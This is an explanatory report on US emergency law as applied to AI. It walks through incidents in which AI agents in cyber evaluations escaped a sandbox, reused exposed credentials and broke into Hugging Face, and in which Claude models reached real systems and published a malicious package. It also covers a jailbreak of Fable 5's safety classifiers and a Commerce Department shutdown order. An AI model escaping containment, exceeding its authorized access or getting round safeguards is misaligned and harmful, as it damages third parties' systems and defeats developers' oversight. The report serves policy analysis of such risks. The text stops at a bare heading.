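# Emergency Powers over Artificial Intelligence in the United States: What Presidents, Agencies and Governors May Do

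## What is an AI emergency, and where do American emergency powers come from?

Emergency powers let officials act faster, or do more, than ordinary law allows when something threatens the public. In the United States, nearly all of these powers come from statutes, most of which Congress wrote with wars, sanctions, shortages or natural disasters in mind. No general law names the official who may act when the threat comes from artificial intelligence. For the purposes of these laws, an AI emergency occurs when an AI system, or someone using one, threatens to cause serious public harm before new legislation or a full trial could help.

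### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented example so far dates from July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it already sold, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI ran them as agents, meaning they could take one action after another without a person approving each step. It had also switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a set of machines with no direct connection to the internet. An internal server supplied the software packages the agents needed.

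According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server on July 8 and used it to reach the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on a message board they had improvised inside the package server. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 server processes, copied four private code repositories, and went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public notice that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group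 METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

How long this lasted depends on what is counted. The break-in at Hugging Face took three days. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on the website of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, puts the agents' time on the internet at four days. That roughly fits Hugging Face's tally of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI's dates imply at least eleven days, from the first escape to July 19, when a monitoring tool alerted the company and agents were still breaking into its infrastructure.

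Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, stopped it and published a notice on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. It had missed earlier chances to respond, starting in May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious scanning, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised package server offline on July 5, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7, one day before the escape. The company concedes that some of these signals could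 have prompted an earlier response.

The federal government mostly watched. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the FBI declined to comment, as Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, a White House official said in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A week after the disclosure, President Trump said he did not want to restrict AI developers, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*. OpenAI itself halted the tests and shut the models down. Although it fully controlled its own computers, the company needed until July 25 to stop all training and use of the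 research model, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

Officials also had little right to be told about the incident. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Congress has passed no law on how companies should report such incidents, the White House's new framework for advanced models contains no process for reporting them publicly, and existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on September 30. Unlike a subpoena, the invitation did not require him to appear.

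Criminal law fits the incident badly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not look to the statute as it now stands for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, sees more room for one, arguing that after the second or third such hack a developer can no longer claim not to know what its agents may do. Each new disclosure strengthens that argument, although knowing that a system might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is breaking in now. A prosecution also begins only after the damage, as did the civil suit that a private group, Legal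 Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed in a California court on September 29, asking for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after recognizing that the target was real. In another, a model published a malicious software package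 that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That distinction matters to the engineers who must prevent the next incident, but much less to an official deciding whether to step in, because either way a system did harm that its developer had not intended and learned of late. Britain's AI Security Institute has since reported unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs with Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In September OpenAI apologized because its models had entered Australian government websites in June (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The Australian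 prime minister said that officials had heard nothing about it for almost three months, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

### Three test cases

Under American law the source of a threat matters at least as much as its size. Three cases show the difference.

In the *foreign attack case*, a foreign government or group uses AI to attack American systems. Anthropic has already reported a similar case, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers directed its AI in a campaign against 30 entities in September 2025. Two senators cited the report when they asked the National Cyber Director to prepare a response (Friedman (2025), in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*). The president has the most law to draw on in this case. The International Emergency Economic Powers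 Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets a president block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests, and the military and intelligence agencies already direct much of their work at foreign adversaries.

In the *dangerous model case*, an American company offers a model that officials think is too dangerous to be available. It would most likely be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Federal officials have not settled on a more exact definition; one person familiar with the White House framework told Axios that the government in effect trusts companies to know when they are building one. If the company runs the model on its own computers and sells access, it can switch the model off. But if it has published the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and no order to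 the company can recall those copies.

In one such case, the Commerce Department issued a directive on June 12, 2026 that forced Anthropic to pull its Fable 5 model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department acted under export controls, the rules on sending goods, software or technology abroad or releasing them to foreign nationals. Officials could use these rules because the model was on sale to everyone, including foreigners.

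In the *loss-of-control case*, of which the July incident is an example, an AI system acts against the intentions of its American developer and no foreign party is involved. IEEPA and export controls then provide little authority, because they require a foreign connection. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such requirement, but Congress designed it to get goods produced, not to stop a running computer program. It lets the president prioritize defense orders, allocate materials and collect information from industry.

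Officials may not know at first which case they are facing. When Hugging Face published its notice on July 16, it knew that an AI agent had broken in, but the two companies did not link the attack to OpenAI until July 20. For those four days, nobody in Washington could have safely ruled out a foreign attacker. An order based on a foreign threat would have lost its factual basis once the companies made that link.

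### What the Constitution gives the president

The Constitution gives the president no general emergency power. It assigns most of the crisis powers it mentions to Congress, which may provide for calling out the militia against insurrections and invasions. The clause on suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, is also in the article on Congress. The president commands the armed forces, may summon Congress on extraordinary occasions, and must take care that the laws are faithfully executed.

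Courts have read those duties to allow some unilateral action. In the Prize Cases of 1863, the Supreme Court held that a president may meet an armed attack with force without waiting for Congress. That ruling supports presidential action in the foreign attack case, at least if the attack resembles war, but it gives the president very little authority over an American company whose test has gone wrong.

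For other powers, the president needs a statute, and some statutes become available only after a formal declaration under the National Emergencies Act. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it binds a private company only as far as a statute or the Constitution already allows. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security directed agencies to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. CyberScoop (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration had tried not to make the order regulatory.

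### The steel seizure case

The leading decision on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger troops in the field, and on April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress the next day. Congress took no action, and the steel companies sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against the president, six to three.

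Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, thought that a president in a grave emergency could preserve the status quo until Congress decided what to do, and pointed to earlier presidents who had done so.

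Later courts have relied more on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress.

| Jackson's category | The president's power | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest: the president's own powers plus all that Congress can delegate | After declaring a national emergency, the president uses IEEPA to bar American cloud companies from renting computers to a foreign hacking group |
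| Congress has neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain: the president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | With no statute on the point, the president orders an American developer to shut down a system that has spread to other companies' computers |
| The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress | At its lowest: the act stands only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control | The president has an AI company's internal messages intercepted outside the surveillance laws that Congress has made the exclusive route |

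An order in the first category can still be unconstitutional, for instance if it violates freedom of speech. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property and Truman had followed none of them.

The hard disputes over AI would be about whether an order falls in the second category or the third, which often depends on what congressional silence means. Suppose a president ordered the shutdown in the middle row while the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security give such orders, sat in Congress without a vote. The company would argue that Congress had declined to grant the power, as it had in 1947. The government could reply that in 1947 Congress rejected the idea while writing a law on the subject, and that a stalled bill is much weaker evidence of refusal. Silence has sometimes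 helped presidents. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long gone along with similar settlements, and it described Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum. But that case concerned a deal with a foreign government, and a shutdown order against an American company with no foreign party involved would be much more like the steel mill seizure.

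### Who holds which powers

Congress can legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists. One is the power to regulate interstate commerce, which easily covers companies that sell AI services across the country, so Congress could pass an AI emergency law. The president carries out the laws Congress has passed. Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and a statute often names the official who holds the power. If the FBI concluded that a model was dangerous, it could not require the developer to get an export license; it would have to persuade the Commerce Department to do so.

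Unlike the federal government, each state has the police power, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. A state legislature can therefore act without a specific grant of power, as long as it respects the state and federal constitutions and its law is not preempted, meaning displaced by valid federal law. A governor, like a president, still needs a legal basis for any particular order, usually a state statute. If a company in San Francisco lost control of an AI system, California could therefore start with broader authority than the federal government, but its officials would have far less reach beyond the state's borders. That limit could matter quickly, since the agents that left OpenAI's sandbox were inside another company's servers within three days.

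## Can the president declare a national emergency over AI?

A president could declare a national emergency over AI at any time, without approval from Congress or a court. The declaration alone would not require an AI company to do anything. Its effect would depend on which other statutes the president then invoked. The most useful of them, IEEPA, applies only to threats that come largely from abroad.

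### The steps of a declaration

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when presidents were still relying on four emergency declarations, one of them from 1933. The Act ended the powers that rested on those declarations and set a procedure for declaring new emergencies (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*).

The president first declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials may use emergency powers only after the president names the provisions of law they will act under. The president can name these in the declaration or in later executive orders, and so can add powers as a crisis develops. The president must also promptly send Congress copies of all significant orders, and a report on spending after each six-month period.

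If President Trump had declared an emergency on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI told the public about its escaped agents, each house of Congress would have had until January 21, 2027 to meet and consider a vote on ending it. The first spending report would be due about three months later. The emergency would lapse on July 21, 2027 unless the president published a renewal notice and sent it to Congress in the 90 days before that date. The Act does not limit the number of renewals.

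It also contains no definition of "emergency". The president has "near total discretion" to decide what counts, according to one participant in Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform*. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), wants judges to enforce the word's ordinary meaning of a sudden, unexpected crisis. He cites a House report that preceded IEEPA and described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief". The July escape would pass such a test, but a slow loss of jobs to AI would not.

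Judges can review disputes over the legality of emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*. It is much less clear whether they may reject a president's finding that an emergency exists. The Trump administration told the Supreme Court in a recent tariff case that judges may not, and the Court decided the case without resolving the question.

Presidents once used this discretion sparingly outside of sanctions. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks. Trump then declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. He declared nine more emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in President Biden's four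 years. On that record, a president would not need to wait for an AI disaster to declare an emergency.

### What a declaration does by itself

Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions containing powers that become available when a president declares a national emergency. They cover subjects from military deployment to agriculture, and some of the powers are drastic, such as taking over communications facilities. But a declaration adds no powers beyond those in the provisions. In 2025 Trump threatened to declare an emergency to keep control of Washington's police after a 30-day legal limit ran out, but Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions gives a president any authority over that police force. A declaration meant to shut down a company's AI model could fail in the same way if no available statute lets an official order the shutdown.

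A declaration from anyone other than the president has even less effect. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech changed no law, because only the president can make a formal declaration under the Act, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed. Sanders asked instead for "immediate and bold action" from Congress, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

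Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. The new majority could pass it, subject to a veto, but could not make Trump declare an emergency. He said in July that he did not want to restrict AI developers.

### How Congress can end an emergency

Congress has little more control over ending an emergency than over starting one. The original National Emergencies Act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983, and Congress later amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency will do so, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of each house to end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border wall emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to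 override him, well short of two-thirds.

The Act sets deadlines meant to force a vote. A committee has 15 days to report a termination resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote on it. But these deadlines are internal rules, which either house may change. In March 2025 the House suspended the deadlines for one of the tariff emergencies by adopting a measure under which the remaining days of its session did not count as calendar days.

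After an emergency ends, the Act preserves pending proceedings and any penalties that people incurred while it was in force. This could matter if officials at first misread an AI incident. If a president had declared an emergency on July 16, blaming a foreign government for the Hugging Face intrusion, and ended it on July 20, a company that disobeyed an order in between could still face a penalty, although it could argue in court that the order had never been lawful.

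### What IEEPA allows

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and each new threat requires its own declaration.

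The president may then investigate, block, regulate, prohibit, or "direct and compel" a wide range of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. IEEPA therefore requires a foreign connection in both the threat and the property. An American company's deal with a foreign customer can meet the property requirement without meeting the threat requirement.

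Orders under IEEPA bind private companies and individuals, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The orders usually freeze property without transferring ownership. The president can take ownership only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, as Goitein notes, and then only of a foreign enemy's property.

Congress has also put some transactions beyond the president's reach under IEEPA. The best known exception is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, commercial or not. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds. A separate exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

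Courts have already applied these exceptions to a popular digital product. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to ban transactions with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, finding that it probably violated the Berman Amendment because people used the app to share films, photographs and other informational materials. Congress later passed a law on TikTok that did not depend on IEEPA.

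An AI company could make a similar argument. It would be strongest for published model weights, because anyone can download and study these files and the statute protects information regardless of format. The government could reply that weights are working software, more like a machine than a book. It could also cite the amendment's exception for exports that certain export control provisions already cover.

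The argument is harder for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material that exists in full at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot composes its answer after the customer asks. But a judge would not have to accept Treasury's reading, and the TikTok rulings show that judges may apply the amendment to technology Congress did not have in mind.

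### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

The leading decision on IEEPA is now the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145%. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

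The government relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court that a tariff is a tax, and that no one had found a statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, and none of the others allows the president to raise revenue. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

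This reasoning does not affect ordinary sanctions. The Court described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. It declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A president could therefore still forbid American AI companies from serving a foreign hacking group. A fee on each foreign customer of an American model would probably fail, because it would raise revenue and might also be a tax on exports.

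It is harder to predict how the justices would treat a new and far-reaching use of IEEPA that raised no revenue, such as an order to take a leading model off the market. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied in part on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the text gave the same result. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, the part of Roberts's opinion on major questions therefore lacked a majority and is not binding precedent.

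The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs laws. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the power to impose them in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, but he accepted that Congress may mean to give presidents flexibility in other foreign matters. A ban on foreign sales of an AI model would therefore be easier to defend than a tariff. The statute also includes the word "prohibit," and presidents have prohibited foreign transactions for decades. An order that also cut off American customers would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to explain how a purely domestic sale involved foreign property.

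The 2026 decision also weakened the argument that Congress's silence can signal consent to a president's action. That argument had succeeded in *Dames & Moore*, the 1981 case on claims against Iran, which the 2026 opinion called "exceedingly narrow". A president without clear authority over an AI company could still cite *Dames & Moore*, but would be less likely to succeed.

The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings. The tariffs therefore stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers, more than a year after Trump announced the first of them. He then proclaimed new tariffs under a different statute. A president who lost a case over an AI order might likewise turn to another legal power, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5.

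### Declarations that already exist

The president would not need a new declaration in some AI emergencies, because several earlier declarations cover threats that could involve AI. Others could serve as templates for a new one.

| Declaration | Who acts under it | What it allows | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber activity, Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Treasury secretary | Freezing the American property of foreign people behind serious cyberattacks, which also stops Americans from dealing with them | Sanctions on a foreign group that attacks with AI |
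| Technology supply chains, Executive Order 13873 (2019) | Commerce secretary | Banning or setting conditions on risky technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control | Keeping a Chinese AI service out of American systems |
| Energy, Executive Order 14156 (January 20, 2025) | Heads of several agencies | Using emergency powers in other laws to increase energy supply | More electricity for data centers, but no restraint on a model |
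| Bulk-power system (August 26, 2026) | Energy secretary | Banning risky foreign grid equipment and setting conditions on equipment already in place | Protection of the grid against foreign sabotage |

The cyber declaration is the most relevant, and presidents of both parties have renewed it. In June 2025 Trump narrowed the order so that its sanctions apply only to foreign persons, which rules out using it against an American developer. The supply chain order has a similar limit but can affect a product with many American users. In 2024 the Commerce Department used it to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. If the dangerous model came from a Chinese company, this order would be an obvious place to start.

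In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in AI and two other technologies, and used IEEPA to restrict American investment in those technologies in China. His order shows that a president can treat AI development as a national emergency when the developers are foreign, but it doesn't help a president act against a model built in the United States.

The two electricity declarations treat AI mainly as a reason to protect the power supply. A 2025 order implementing the energy emergency, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (2025), ties the country's lead in technology to reliable energy. Goitein doubts that any energy emergency existed, since the United States was the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas. The energy emergency declaration could still be a useful legal precedent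 because it rests on the National Emergencies Act without IEEPA. It shows that a president can declare an emergency over a domestic problem and then look for powers in other statutes.

The newest declaration, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, follows the IEEPA pattern. It begins with a finding that foreign actors are creating and exploiting weaknesses in the grid. According to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026), the administration reasoned that investment in AI, data centers and manufacturing had made a successful attack more damaging. Willrich (2026) reported in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* that the order warns foreign equipment may contain hidden digital access.

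The energy secretary has 120 days, until December 24, to identify the equipment and manufacturers that the ban covers, according to the American Public Power Association, and may make exceptions case by case. An AI declaration could likewise cite a foreign threat, impose a broad prohibition and leave the details to a cabinet secretary. The president could announce such a ban quickly, but applying it in full would take months, far too long for an incident like the one in July.

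This was also the second declaration over the same danger. In 2020, Trump had declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the grid through the White House's *Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*. The threat may be serious, but after six years it is hardly sudden. If critics persuaded judges to enforce the ordinary meaning of "emergency", declarations like this one would be among the first at risk.

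### The three test cases

**The foreign attack case.** Suppose a foreign military unit rents American cloud servers and uses AI agents to attack hospitals. The threat comes from abroad, and the unit's accounts are property in which foreigners have an interest. Treasury could sanction the unit under the 2015 declaration, and the cloud company would then have to stop serving it. Sanctions would achieve much less if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers at home, because they might own nothing that American officials could freeze. Officials would also have to identify the attackers, who work hard to hide who they are.

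The president could declare an emergency over a dangerous AI model, but the model would come from an American company. The government's best argument would be that the threat comes from foreign hackers or terrorists who would use it. That could support a ban on providing the model to foreign customers, subject to the Berman Amendment. If the company could not tell foreign users from American ones, the ban might force it to withdraw the model from everyone. An order written to cut off Americans as well would have much weaker support. If the company had already published the weights, the president could try to stop American websites from distributing them abroad, but that would not recall existing copies.

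IEEPA fits the loss-of-control case worst. In the July incident, nobody abroad had directed the agents. A government lawyer might argue that OpenAI's property involves a foreign interest because the company has foreign investors, such as Japan's SoftBank. Even if a judge accepted that, the threat would still have begun inside the United States.

Harm to a foreign country does not meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat to the United States either. When OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites in June, an American system endangered foreigners. The case for using IEEPA would be stronger if an AI system copied itself to servers overseas and attacked American networks from there, since a substantial part of the threat would then come from abroad. IEEPA might therefore become available only after the attempt to contain the system had failed. Even then, it would mainly let the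 president block dealings with the foreign companies hosting the copies, and would give him little authority over the developer's own computers.

The National Emergencies Act itself does not require a foreign threat, so a president could still declare an emergency over the loss of control over an AI system. Officials would then have to find a suitable power among the other statutes that a declaration activates. The energy emergency shows that this approach is possible, but Congress wrote none of those statutes to stop a runaway AI system.

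### Should emergencies expire automatically?

*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that presidents often try to turn emergency powers into unlimited authority. The plurality in the tariff case shared some of this worry. Roberts observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

Critics of different political views want emergencies to end automatically unless Congress votes to continue them. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, has proposed a 30-day limit. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced after the border wall declaration, would set the same limit. According to Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers*, an emergency that Congress approved would last one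 year under the bill, and each renewal would need another vote. A Republican-led Senate committee passed the bill with Democratic support. The libertarian Cato Institute would allow about 20 days for most emergencies and 90 for those under IEEPA. Canaparo (2022), in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, testimony from the conservative Heritage Foundation, goes further and would let only Congress declare most emergencies.

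The usual reply is that presidents need to act quickly. Goitein, a leading critic of the present system, accepts that Congress cannot always act quickly enough and that this is why emergency powers exist. This is a strong argument against requiring Congress to declare an AI emergency, since an incident like the one in July can spread within days, but a much weaker one against automatic expiry, because the president could still act on the first day. Had Trump declared an emergency on July 21, a 30-day limit would have run until August 20, three weeks after OpenAI shut down the last version it found of the research model.

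Expiry would do more harm in the foreign attack case. Sanctions on a hacking group may need to last for years, and the group might wait for Congress to miss a deadline. Congress would also have to vote every year on dozens of programs, most of them uncontroversial. Cato's longer period for IEEPA would give Congress more time for the first vote but would still require the yearly votes. Lee's original bill instead kept most emergencies that relied on IEEPA alone under the existing rules. That would protect sanctions against foreign hackers, but it would leave Congress with its current weak check on the emergency law a president would be most likely to use over AI.

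## Can the government order a company to withdraw an AI model?

No federal statute clearly lets an official order an American company to stop offering an AI model to Americans. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order had that effect. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models without a government license. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department relied on export controls, which do not require the president to declare an emergency. It withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

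### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

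The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with the company and spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Freifeld 2026).

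Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company had refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

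At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported, but did not say what had created that risk.

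The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The shutdown affected many people whom officials had no reason to fear. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

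### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order. The company said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

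On June 30 Anthropic added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every other model it tried on the same task produced the same demonstration, and it named eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak gave hackers nothing they could not already get from other models on the market.

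These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a lot of money at stake. But the government offered less evidence publicly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at the center agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also sided with the company in an open letter two days after the order.

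Officials could still have had a reason to act. Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. A successful bypass within three days of launch may have looked like the first step toward one. But the same worry applies to every powerful model that depends on safeguards, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. That added to suspicions that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models.

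Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. A shared scale would have shown which facts Commerce and the company disagreed about, though it would not have settled the dispute.

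### How the order ended

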